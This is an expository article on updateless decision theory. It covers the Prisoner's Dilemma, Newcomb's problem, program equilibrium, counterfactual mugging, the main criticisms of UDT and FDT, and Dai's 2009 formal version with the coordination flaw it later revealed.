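# Updateless decision theory and opponents that do not maximise their stipulated payoff

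## Games, payoffs and predictable players

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should follow the policy with the highest expected utility according to its prior beliefs, where a policy is a complete mapping from possible observations to actions. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the result depends partly on things outside its control, and game theory covers the cases where some of those things are other agents' choices. UDT matters most in games where one agent can predict what another will do.

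Expected utility is the most basic of them. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an act A and the possible states of the world S,

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S).

An agent that maximises expected utility picks the act for which this sum is largest. The probability is specified "if A" because an act can change how likely an outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely.

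### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tried it on two colleagues in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor invites to confess against each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the game the following payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first in each cell.

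| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the agent believes that the other player will cooperate with probability q, cooperating has an expected utility of 2q and defecting has an expected utility of 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1. For every value of q, defecting is therefore the agent's best response, meaning the act with the highest expected utility given its beliefs about the other player. Defection also strictly dominates cooperation, which means that it gives the agent a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

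The other player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would have preferred the 2 from mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting.

The dominance argument has the same form as the student's argument. It avoids his mistake only if q stays the same whichever way the agent chooses. In the ordinary game q does stay the same, because the players choose simultaneously, which is more about information than timing. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* explains that game theorists call two choices simultaneous when each player chooses without knowing the other's action. A player may still know a good deal about the kind of chooser it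 faces, and Newcomb's problem depends on that sort of knowledge.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, which Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has already predicted what the agent will do. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent has grounds to think that the prediction is "almost certainly" right, though Nozick does not make the being infallible.

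| | Being predicted one box | Being predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential and causal decision theory give opposite answers here because the "if" in the expected-utility formula means something different in each. In evidential decision theory it expresses ordinary conditional probability, the probability of the state given that the agent has performed the act. Suppose that the being is right 99 times in 100 whichever way the agent chooses, and that utility is proportional to money. Taking one box has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and taking both has 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so evidential decision theory recommends taking one box.

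The causal theorist objects that nothing the agent does now can move money into or out of the opaque box. Robert Stalnaker, in a letter of 1972, proposed replacing the conditional probability with the probability of a subjunctive conditional, such as "if the agent were to take one box, the being would have predicted one box". Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked out the proposal in 1978. Since the act has no influence on a past prediction, the probability of this conditional is just the probability, p, that the being predicted one box. Taking one box then has an expected utility of 1,000,000p, and taking both has 1,000,000p + 1,000. Taking both is better by exactly 1,000 whatever p is, just as defection is better by exactly 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

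The two theories agree about the student, because studying is both evidence of passing and a cause of it. They disagree only when an act is evidence of something good that it does not cause.

Defenders of one-boxing argue that people who take one box tend to end up richer than people who take both, as Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* explains. Causal theorists answer that the problem is unusual in rewarding irrationality, and that even an agent facing a perfect predictor would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

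Part of this dispute is over what the agent is evaluating. Comparing how one-boxers and two-boxers fare ranks dispositions, or settled tendencies to act in certain ways, whereas the causal calculation ranks two acts after the disposition has influenced the being's prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory notes that a causal theorist can accept both rankings, holding that it may be rational before the prediction to cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still irrational to take one box afterwards. That position is consistent, but it gives an agent good reason to become someone who will later act irrationally by the agent's own standards.

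Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that Newcomb's problem is already present in that more familiar game. One way to predict an agent is to watch what a replica of it does in the same predicament. The most readily available replica, even if a poor one, is another person facing the same choice. The matrix above has this structure. A player that defects collects a sure 1, plus a further 2 if the other player cooperates. The 1 corresponds to the thousand dollars and the 2 to the million.

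The two theories disagree only if the other player is a good enough replica of the agent. Let a be the probability that both players choose alike, whichever way the agent goes. By the evidential calculation, cooperating is worth 2a and defecting is worth 3(1 − a) + a, or 3 − 2a, so cooperating is better when a exceeds 3/4. Lewis gives the general threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small sure gain to the large uncertain one. For Newcomb's sums r is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005, so the theories conflict even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. Lewis thought it rational to take both boxes and to defect, however alike the two players might be. Some philosophers, among them Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez, reject the identification of the Prisoner's Dilemma with Newcomb's problem and hold that the two differ in important ways.

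### Players that others can read

Lewis's prisoners resemble each other, but neither responds to the other. The situation is different when one player can predict the other's move and adjust its own. The predicted player's disposition then has consequences of its own, before that player acts.

Being predictable can hurt a player. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. An opponent who can predict the agent's choice wins every round, so the standard advice is to choose at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a player may profit from being predictable, because others might cooperate with it only if they foresee that it will cooperate in return. The philosopher David Gauthier called players "transparent" if their intentions are completely visible to others. But transparency alone does not explain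 why anyone should expect a player to carry out a visible intention if it would gain by ignoring it, a question raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Computer programs close that gap, since the program another player inspects is the same one that chooses the move. In this version of the game, each player submits a program, which can read the other's text before it returns a move. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard explored the idea in the 1980s, and Tennenholtz (2004) gave it its standard form in *Program Equilibrium*. Tennenholtz considers the program "if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect", which Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

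If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player who deviated gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. With the same payoffs, mutual cooperation is still not an equilibrium when players choose moves directly.

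A causal decision theorist can endorse submitting CliqueBot, because the submission causally affects what the other program returns. The tension of Newcomb's problem reappears when the program runs. Critch points out that by the time a program outputs its cooperative move, the other program has already read its source code, and that reading is how the program benefits. A program that re-evaluated its move on causal grounds at that point would defect, and an opponent able to read its code would predict this.

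CliqueBot is also fragile. Two otherwise identical copies will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Researchers have since found programs that cooperate with a much wider range of opponents by proving facts about what those opponents will do. Readable source code does not guarantee cooperation, however. Tennenholtz proves that the payoffs available in program equilibria are exactly those that players can reach by some combination of (possibly randomised) moves and that give each player at least what it could secure against opponents trying to minimise its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, the payoff from mutual defection, so two programs that defect unconditionally also form a program equilibrium.

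### Stipulated payoffs

CliqueBot's threat to defect works on a player that prefers a payoff of 2 to a payoff of 1. The numbers in the matrix are stipulated payoffs, which the description of the game assigns to each player for each outcome, whether or not the player acts on them. Game theorists normally assume that players do act on them, for two rather different reasons.

One reason is almost a matter of definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) sets out the standard formalism, in which a player's utility function represents that player's preferences over outcomes. If a prisoner confesses less readily than the matrix implies because he cares about his friend, the theorist has written down the wrong matrix. Critch says the argument for defection holds as long as the payoffs are "truly represented", with any damage to a defector's reputation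 already counted in them. Arbital, an online reference work, adds that in the prison story the prisoners' utility must rise in strict proportion to the years of prison they avoid.

The other reason for the assumption is that it makes opponents predictable. Robert Stalnaker held that the acts of other agents are, like chance events, "just facts about an uncertain world", and that their utilities matter to an agent only because they help it predict what the others will do. Most standard solution concepts include such a prediction, since, as Halpern and Moses (2014) observe, they typically assume that each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others' strategies.

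If the agent's payoff for defecting alone is cut from 3 to 1 and the other player's payoffs stay the same, the agent's best choice depends on its prediction of the other player's move. Defecting now gives the agent 1 whatever happens, while cooperating gives it an expected 2q, where q is the probability it assigns to the other player cooperating. It should therefore cooperate if q is greater than 1/2. Defection is still dominant for the other player, so an agent that trusts the stipulated payoffs infers that the other player will defect, and defects as well. If the other player is in fact a program that always cooperates, the agent gets 1 when it could have got 2 by cooperating.

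In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent does not need to infer the other player's move from the payoffs, because defection is the best response to every independent move. The agent loses this advantage when players submit programs that can read each other's source code. Its best submission against CliqueBot, which cooperates only with copies of itself, is CliqueBot. Its best submission against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, or DefectBot, which always defects, is any program that will defect. The best program therefore depends on what the other player submits, and the payoffs help to predict that submission only if the other player acts on them.

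A theorist could always keep the assumption by assigning CooperateBot new utilities that its behaviour maximises. But the theorist would have to observe or inspect the program first to know which utilities to assign, and could then predict its behaviour just as well without them. Epistemic game theory, the branch of the field that models players' beliefs explicitly, has a more useful approach, which is to allow players to believe that their opponents will choose irrationally. An agent with such beliefs can still calculate a best response, provided that the opponent's move does not depend on what kind of agent it faces.

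The economist Ken Binmore, whom Barasz and colleagues quote, compared a player who can cope only with opponents that reason as he does to a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that he would have won if the others had played correctly. Binmore thought that rational play should include the ability to exploit an opponent's mistakes. Exploitation is simple against a program that always cooperates but riskier against a player that can foresee it. This raises the question of what an agent should do when the other player does not maximise its stipulated payoff.

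## Why choose a policy rather than an act

The dispute over Newcomb's problem showed that causal theorists judge an agent's disposition and its acts separately, and so accept that a rational disposition may produce irrational acts. UDT removes this separation by counting an act as right if the policy that is best by the agent's prior prescribes it. Wei Dai proposed the idea on the online forum LessWrong in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). People have since argued for it from different premises, and some of their arguments support less than the full theory.

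### A plan the agent abandons

The best-known argument starts from a case that Vladimir Nesov described in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). An honest being called Omega, which can predict what anyone would do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent first hears of the game when Omega arrives, reports that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

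Nesov rules out the ordinary reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so paying cannot earn it a reputation. It also had no chance to bind itself beforehand, for instance by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused.

Dai wrote the case as a short program in which the agent starts with 100. If its policy is to pay, it ends with 0 when it loses the toss and 10,100 when it wins, an expected value of 5,050. If its policy is to refuse, it ends with 100 either way. With these sums, paying is the better policy even if Omega predicts poorly, as long as the probability that Omega predicts payment is more than one percentage point higher for an agent that would pay than for one that would refuse.

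Most agents in decision theory update on their observations by dropping every possibility the observations rule out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. After losing the toss, an updating agent would end with 0 if it paid and 100 if it refused, so it refuses. Before the toss, it would have chosen the policy of paying, so it is dynamically inconsistent. Under the corresponding ideal, which Wolfgang Schwarz defines in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a plan is rational to choose in advance if and only if it is rational to implement.

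LessWrong's wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* compares the problem to hyperbolic discounting, in which people value a reward roughly in inverse proportion to its delay. Such a person may be indifferent between $100 in one week and $200 in two weeks, though a year earlier they would clearly have preferred the $200. The comparison is imperfect because the discounter's preferences change as the rewards get closer, whereas the agent facing Omega values money as much as before and has only learned how a coin fell.

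In most situations, planning and updating lead to the same choices. If the payoff after each observation depends only on what the agent does after that observation, the best policy combines the best response to each observation. MacAskill overlooks this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He objects that an agent judging by its prior would choose an avocado sandwich because it once expected to prefer avocado, even after tasting both fillings and finding that it prefers hummus. Abram Demski replied that a policy can depend on what the agent has tasted, and that the best policy by the prior is to choose whichever filling the agent finds nicer. Counterfactual mugging is different because the payment after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails.

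The argument for paying therefore needs two premises. The first is that paying is the best policy before the toss, which hardly anyone disputes. The second, disputed premise is that learning the result gives the agent no good reason to depart from that policy.

### Rewriting the agent

A decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it, and could change its own decision procedure, would choose not to. Causal and evidential decision theory both fail this test. If an agent following either theory learned today that Omega may toss its coin tomorrow, it would rewrite itself to pay. If following a theory leads an agent to replace that theory, the argument goes, the agent might as well start with the replacement.

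Stastny describes how such a rewrite would work in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023). The agent cannot foresee every problem, so it makes a "meta-commitment" to act in each one as it would have wanted to commit itself to act, had it known about that problem when it made the meta-commitment. Stastny calls the resulting theory Son of X, where X is the agent's original theory.

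Son of X is not quite UDT, because it inherits X's beliefs at the time of the rewrite and X's view of what counts as a consequence. A causal agent that rewrites itself on Monday has a reason to accommodate predictors who examine it from then on, but not one that made its prediction on Sunday. The rewritten agent also still takes into account what it knew before the rewrite. Suppose that Omega bets on whether some digit of π is odd or even, instead of tossing a coin. An agent that knew the digit before it first thought about such games would see no point in committing to pay for the sake of an outcome it knows is arithmetically impossible. An updateless agent might still pay if its prior left the digit uncertain.

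Becoming updateless is also not always attractive. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai imagines a population of mostly UDT agents and a few causal agents whom nobody can identify. Random pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. The UDT agents cooperate, since their partner almost certainly reasons as they do, and nearly always get 2. A causal agent defects and nearly always gets 3, so it would do worse if it became updateless. One respondent thought this harmless to UDT, since under any theory an agent benefits when others wrongly believe that its choice matches theirs. That explains the causal agent's advantage, but it also means that not every agent has a reason to become updateless.

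### Not knowing where one is

Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about one's own place in the world, such as what time it is or which of several copies one is. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein gave an example in 1997, the absent-minded driver. A driver is on a motorway with two exits. The first leads somewhere dangerous, which is worth 0, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If he misses both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look identical, and he will not remember whether he has already passed one.

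Because he cannot tell the exits apart, his policy is a single number p, the probability of driving on at whatever exit he reaches. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the policy is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose that he reaches an exit and decides to work out where he is. On his plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so three arrivals in five are at the first. If he gives that position a probability of 3/5 and chooses p afresh for the rest of the journey, he maximises

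(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p),

and the best value of p falls to 1/3. From the start of the journey that policy is worth only 1. He has talked himself out of a better plan without learning anything, since he knew all along that he would arrive at an exit.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that the driver has made a mistake, because at either exit he controls only what he does there. If he expects to drive on with probability 2/3 at the other exit, driving on now is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, while leaving is worth 0 and 4. Weighted by the probabilities of being at each exit, 3/5 and 2/5, both options come to 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. The example therefore does not refute updating, but it does show that an updating driver has to get right two things that are easy to get wrong: the probability of each position and the extent of his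 control. A driver who evaluates policies from the start of the journey does not have to work out either.

This is a bigger advantage when people cannot agree on the probability. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a sleeper once or twice depending on a coin toss and make her forget any earlier waking, and philosophers have long argued over whether she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3. *Anthropic Decision Theory* applies the updateless approach to such problems. Stastny thinks the case for UDT rests mostly on them. In his view, rival ways of assigning these probabilities rely on metaphysical stories about how the world "samples" observers, and they can lead an agent to accept sets of bets that guarantee a loss. A drawback of UDT, which Dai acknowledged in 2023, is that it turns a disagreement about probabilities into a disagreement about preferences, such as whether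 to count a correct guess at each waking. Dai did not know where those preferences should come from.

### What a decision is

Dai was originally interested in indexical uncertainty, not Omega. His *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) includes Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, but most of the list is about other things. He wanted to know how to make decisions if all possible worlds exist, how to act under uncertainty about unproved mathematics, how to allow for the possibility that the universe is not computable, and how to design an agent that cares about the external world and not only its own sensory inputs. He also asked what decisions are, and which of their consequences an agent should consider.

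If an agent is itself a computation, its code and input already determine its output, so it is not obvious what there is left to choose. In 2009, Dai proposed viewing the choice from inside the computation. The agent does not yet know its own output, and it can work out what would follow from each possible output. The consequences include everything that depends on that output, wherever the world contains the same computation or one logically tied to it, such as a predictor's model of the agent. Dai wrote in 2012 that, before he had this idea, he had considered the view that nobody can change the quantum wavefunction, and that a person making a decision selects the branch in which their consciousness continues.

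Dai's account explains why an agent might count Omega's prediction among the consequences of its choice, but not why the agent should still care about that prediction once the coin has landed tails. An agent could accept Dai's account, rule out heads because the coin landed tails, and keep its $100. Deriving UDT from the account therefore requires a separate argument against updating.

### Possibilities known to be false

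Once the coin has landed tails, the agent knows that it will not receive the $10,000, yet the calculation that favours paying still uses a probability of one half for that outcome. Stastny discusses two ways of justifying payment without relying on this out-of-date probability. The agent might care about what happens in the world where the coin landed heads, perhaps because it believes that this world exists. Alternatively, it might suspect that it is a simulation run by Omega to make the prediction. If it gives this probability s and cares about the real agent outside the simulation, paying gains $10,000 with probability s and costs $100 with probability 1 − s, so it should pay if s is greater than 1/101.

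Neither justification covers every agent. Many agents may not care about worlds that their observations rule out. The simulation argument does not apply to a predictor that works without simulating the agent. Stastny points out that it also fits badly with an honest Omega, because Omega would be telling the simulated agent that the coin landed tails when it had landed heads.

A symmetrical version of the case gives a more direct reply. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result. An agent that always pays is certain to gain $9,900, while one that always refuses gains nothing. The paying agent ends up richer in the actual world, so it is not giving up real money for imaginary money. A causal agent that updates would still refuse, because it treats what it would have done after the other result as fixed and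 sees only a loss of $100. An evidential agent that updates might pay, because its choice is good evidence of what it would have done after the other result. The symmetrical case is therefore a stronger argument against combining updating with causal decision theory than against updating in general, and Nesov's original case offers no guaranteed gain.

One reader of Nesov's post invented a counterpart called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p, so refusing is better if p is more than about a third. When Omega appears, the agent knows it has not met No-mega, but under UDT this does not change what it should do. Another reader answered that a being who rewards refusal is no more likely than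 one who rewards payment, so the two roughly cancel out. Even so, whether an updateless agent should pay depends on its prior over beings it may never meet.

DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, rejects the demand for consistency itself. He draws on Brian Hedden's time-slice rationality, which treats a person before and after learning something as two agents who share values but have different evidence. If the earlier agent can bind the later one to a useful plan, it should. But if it merely forms an intention, the later agent is no more obliged to carry it out than other people are to follow a social norm because somebody has endorsed it. DiGiovanni considers the reply that the later agent is choosing a policy, and that the policy is best even from its current perspective. He answers that this assumes what it needs to prove, because the policy is best only according to the prior,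 which the later agent has good reason to set aside.

Joe Carlsmith, whom DiGiovanni quotes, makes the opposite case with Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him once they reach the city. The traveller would willingly set up a costly device to punish himself for not paying, so Carlsmith wonders why he should not simply pay instead. DiGiovanni compares this to asking why the traveller's mother, who wants him to survive as much as he does, should not burn $5 in the city because a frail and harmless driver demands it. The rescue has already happened, and burning the money would not affect it. The comparison works only if an agent's later self is a separate party, as its mother is, and the payoffs alone do not determine whether it is.

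### Bomb

Much of the published criticism is about functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. An agent following FDT picks the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, given that predictors and copies may be running the same procedure. In a comment on Stastny's post, Dai was happy for people to call FDT a version of UDT but did not endorse FDT himself. He had reservations about its use of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output that it may not actually give. He thought ordinary conditional probabilities might be enough.

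MacAskill's main example against FDT is a case called Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her choice and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the simulation took Right, so the bomb is in Left.

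According to FDT, the agent should take Left. If her procedure output Left, the simulation would almost certainly have output Left too, and there would be no bomb. Judged from the prior, a policy of taking Left saves her $100 nearly every time and kills her once in 10²⁴ cases, so it is the better policy unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill thinks taking Left violates a basic constraint he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of her situation and of the payoff from each option should take the option with the highest payoff. Paying Omega violates the same constraint, so Bomb raises the same kind of problem for UDT, though following the policy leads to a much worse outcome for the agent.

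Demski's reply is that MacAskill describes the problem from a point of view that has already updated. He holds that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across all the cases that procedure could produce. In Bomb, the procedure almost never produces a bomb for an agent who would take Left. On this view, the woman with the note made an extremely good bet and lost. The reply is coherent, but it will persuade only those who already accept that she should honour a bet after learning that she has lost. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by stressing that agent and predictor compute the same function, much as a person who correctly predicts a calculator's answer must compute the same sum. This supports the link between her choice and the prediction, but she can accept that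 link and still ask why it matters now that the bomb is in front of her.

Another reply to MacAskill showed that the case is ambiguous about what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, a real agent who does see one can tell that the predictor has erred. The best policy is then to take Left when it is empty and Right when it is not, so UDT gives the answer MacAskill wants. If the simulated agent did see a bomb, the real agent cannot tell whether she is real or simulated. If she cared only about herself, she could reason that taking Left would kill her if she is real and that her choice would not affect her if she is simulated, and so take Right. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me".

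MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. Depending on what the sign means abroad, the two machines compute the same function or opposite ones. Many predictors also do not run anyone's procedure. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where people come from, and on the most natural reading FDT would then recommend taking both boxes. Demski accepted that these are real difficulties but thought that other theories face them too. He added that UDT has a clear meaning without logical counterfactuals in single-player games with a known structure, where the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility by its prior.

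### What counts as doing better

Defenders of FDT often argue that agents who follow it end up with more utility. Schwarz disputes this in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), using a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An agent who sees the million gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and so does an agent who sees an empty box. Causal agents therefore do better in whichever situation they actually face. FDT agents do better only if the comparison also counts which situations each kind of agent tends to face. Schwarz thinks an engineer designing an agent could reasonably use this second measure, but the best design would then depend on the environment. If someone set out to offer bad options to FDT agents, the engineer should build a different kind of agent.

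Schwarz calls the theory's advice in such cases "insane", but admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. His most distinctive example is Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make his life miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have a much worse life in this case than causal agents. That comparison holds only if the causal agent's father also followed FDT. If each son's father reasoned as the son does, the causal son would probably not exist, which is worse by his own values. As with the transparent boxes, the verdict depends on which agents and situations one includes.

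Schwarz also offers a different way to get some of the benefits. If a prisoner cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own, staying silent becomes the dominant act in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and she can go on following causal decision theory. Evolution may have made people cooperative by shaping what they care about in this way. Stastny's suggestion that an agent might simply care about the world where the coin landed heads uses the same method. It changes the payoffs on which the agent acts without changing its decision theory. The method has limits, since Schwarz's caring agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, though he thinks such situations practically never arise.

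### Choice or commitment

Philosophers had discussed how to keep to a plan long before UDT. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen contrasted two agents who foresee that they will be tempted to abandon their best plan. A sophisticated chooser settles for the best plan it expects to carry out, while a resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because it has adopted it. A resolute chooser who had planned to pay Omega would therefore pay. But in Nesov's case the agent has made no plan, because it did not know about the game. UDT goes further by requiring the agent to follow the plan it would have made if it had known.

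MacAskill prefers to keep the causal theory and apply it to everything, including acts, rules and characters. On this view, which he calls global causal decision theory, the best act in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not what a person with the best character would do, and causal theorists already accept the same about Newcomb's problem. He suspects FDT is an account of which decision procedure is best to have, and finds it odd to present it as a rival to theories of which acts are right.

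UDT can similarly be read as a theory of commitment, on which an agent should make one general commitment, as early as possible, always to act as it would have wanted to bind itself to act. Almost everyone agrees that an agent expecting to meet Omega should bind itself to pay if it can. An agent that made the general commitment would behave much as it would under UDT, but we could describe its walking into an explosion as a harmful result of a worthwhile commitment, without claiming that it is a rational choice at the time.

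However, the commitment has to be real. DiGiovanni suspects that people overestimate how far their intentions bind them, and so may forgo gains in the moment without having had the benefit of commitment. This is less of a worry for the programs described earlier, since the code a player submits makes the move. The commitment reading also applies to fewer cases than UDT. An agent that came into existence already knowing that the coin had landed tails never had an earlier self with a reason to commit, so on this reading it can keep its money.

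Academic philosophers have mostly stayed away from UDT and related theories such as FDT. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a hostile essay, puts the number of academic decision theorists who accept FDT at no more than a handful. Dai himself wrote in 2023 that he was not sure "whether UDT is even on the right track". People seem to have self-centred values that UDT's utility function leaves out. They also cannot read their own source code, so it is unclear how they could work out which other agents' choices are logically tied to theirs. Nobody had settled how to define the conditionals the theory relies on, and Dai found games between several agents more confusing under UDT than under causal decision theory.

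A respondent who works on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning agents, answered that recent progress in that field supports the intuition behind UDT, even if none of the older formal versions is correct. Dai was reluctant to become much more confident that UDT had not been a wrong turn, because in his experience a philosophical approach that seems close to solving a problem tends to run into a series of new ones.

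## How updateless decision theory computes a choice

Dai's short program for counterfactual mugging made two policies easy to compare because he had already specified the consequences of each. A general theory needs a procedure for finding those consequences. Dai described one in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, found a fault in it within a year and replaced it. The fault explains why UDT ranks whole policies rather than single acts.

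### The 2009 version

Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm can read its own source code, S. It receives an input X, a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output string, Y. Dai compares outputs by asking what would follow if S, given X, returned Y instead of some alternative Z. Running S to see what it returns would not help, because the question is what S ought to be.

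The most direct consequences are computational. Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y instead of Z, and someone who knows the program can trace the difference through the rest of its run. There are also logical consequences. If a program never calls S but calls a different subroutine that always gives the same output, or one that returns only the first bit of what S returns, changing the output of S would change that program's run too. Mere resemblance does not create such a link. Two working calculators must give the same answer to the same sum, even if their designs differ. But *Functional Decision Theory* points out that if a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

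Dai treats the universe as a "world program" that runs S somewhere inside it. The full record of one run is the program's execution history. An agent that is unsure which program describes its universe has a list of programs, P1, P2 and so on, and a utility function that ranks combinations of execution histories, one for each program. Dai thought the list should by default cover all mathematical structures, since nobody can rule out that they all exist.

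The agent also needs probabilities, because it usually cannot work out for certain how a program will run. Dai leaves this to a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how likely each combination of histories is if S returns a given output. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the estimate as M(X, Y, E), where E is a combination of histories. The expected utility of returning Y on input X is then

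EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

summed over every E. The algorithm calculates this for each possible Y and returns the one with the highest value. Nobody has settled how a mathematical intuition should work, and Dai called even the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a temporary placeholder.

The formula includes the prior in the utility function rather than as a separate term. If what the agent wants in one world does not depend on what happens in the others, its utility function is a sum of the utilities of the separate histories, each weighted by the prior probability of its world program. Counterfactual mugging has two world programs, one for each side of the coin, and each has a weight of one half.

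### Evidence without an update

This procedure never deletes the worlds that X rules out, but the agent can still learn from experience. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes out. The world program passes S a list of the colours drawn so far, and the prior gives equal weight to every order in which the balls could be drawn.

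Suppose the list contains a single red ball. The prediction p that S returns for this input affects the score only in orders that begin with red, because the program never passes S this input in any other order. In four-ninths of those orders the next ball is red too, so the average contribution of p to the score in them is

(4/9) log p + (5/9) log(1 − p),

which is largest at p = 4/9. An agent that updated on the first draw would give the same answer. The orders that begin with white are still in the sum, but p makes no difference to them, so the agent can ignore them without ever setting their probability to zero.

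### Two copies that must differ

A coordination game exposed the fault. Omega tells an agent that it has just been copied and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy chooses option A or option B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

UDT1, as Dai now calls the 2009 version, considers only the input it has received, so copy 1 must work out what copy 2 will do if copy 1 chooses A. If copy 2 would also choose A, then by symmetry it would choose B if copy 1 chose B, and A and B are both worth nothing. If copy 2 would instead choose B, then by symmetry it would choose A if copy 1 chose B, and A and B are both worth $10. Copy 1 therefore has no reason to prefer either option. If it breaks the tie by picking A, copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, and neither gets anything.

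UDT1 can succeed if we drop the symmetry between the copies. If the mathematical intuition assigns probability 1 to copy 1 choosing A and copy 2 choosing B, each copy will calculate that doing its part is worth $10 and that doing otherwise is worth nothing. But whoever supplied those probabilities has already solved the problem. If they had instead made each copy certain that the other would choose A, both would have chosen B and failed.

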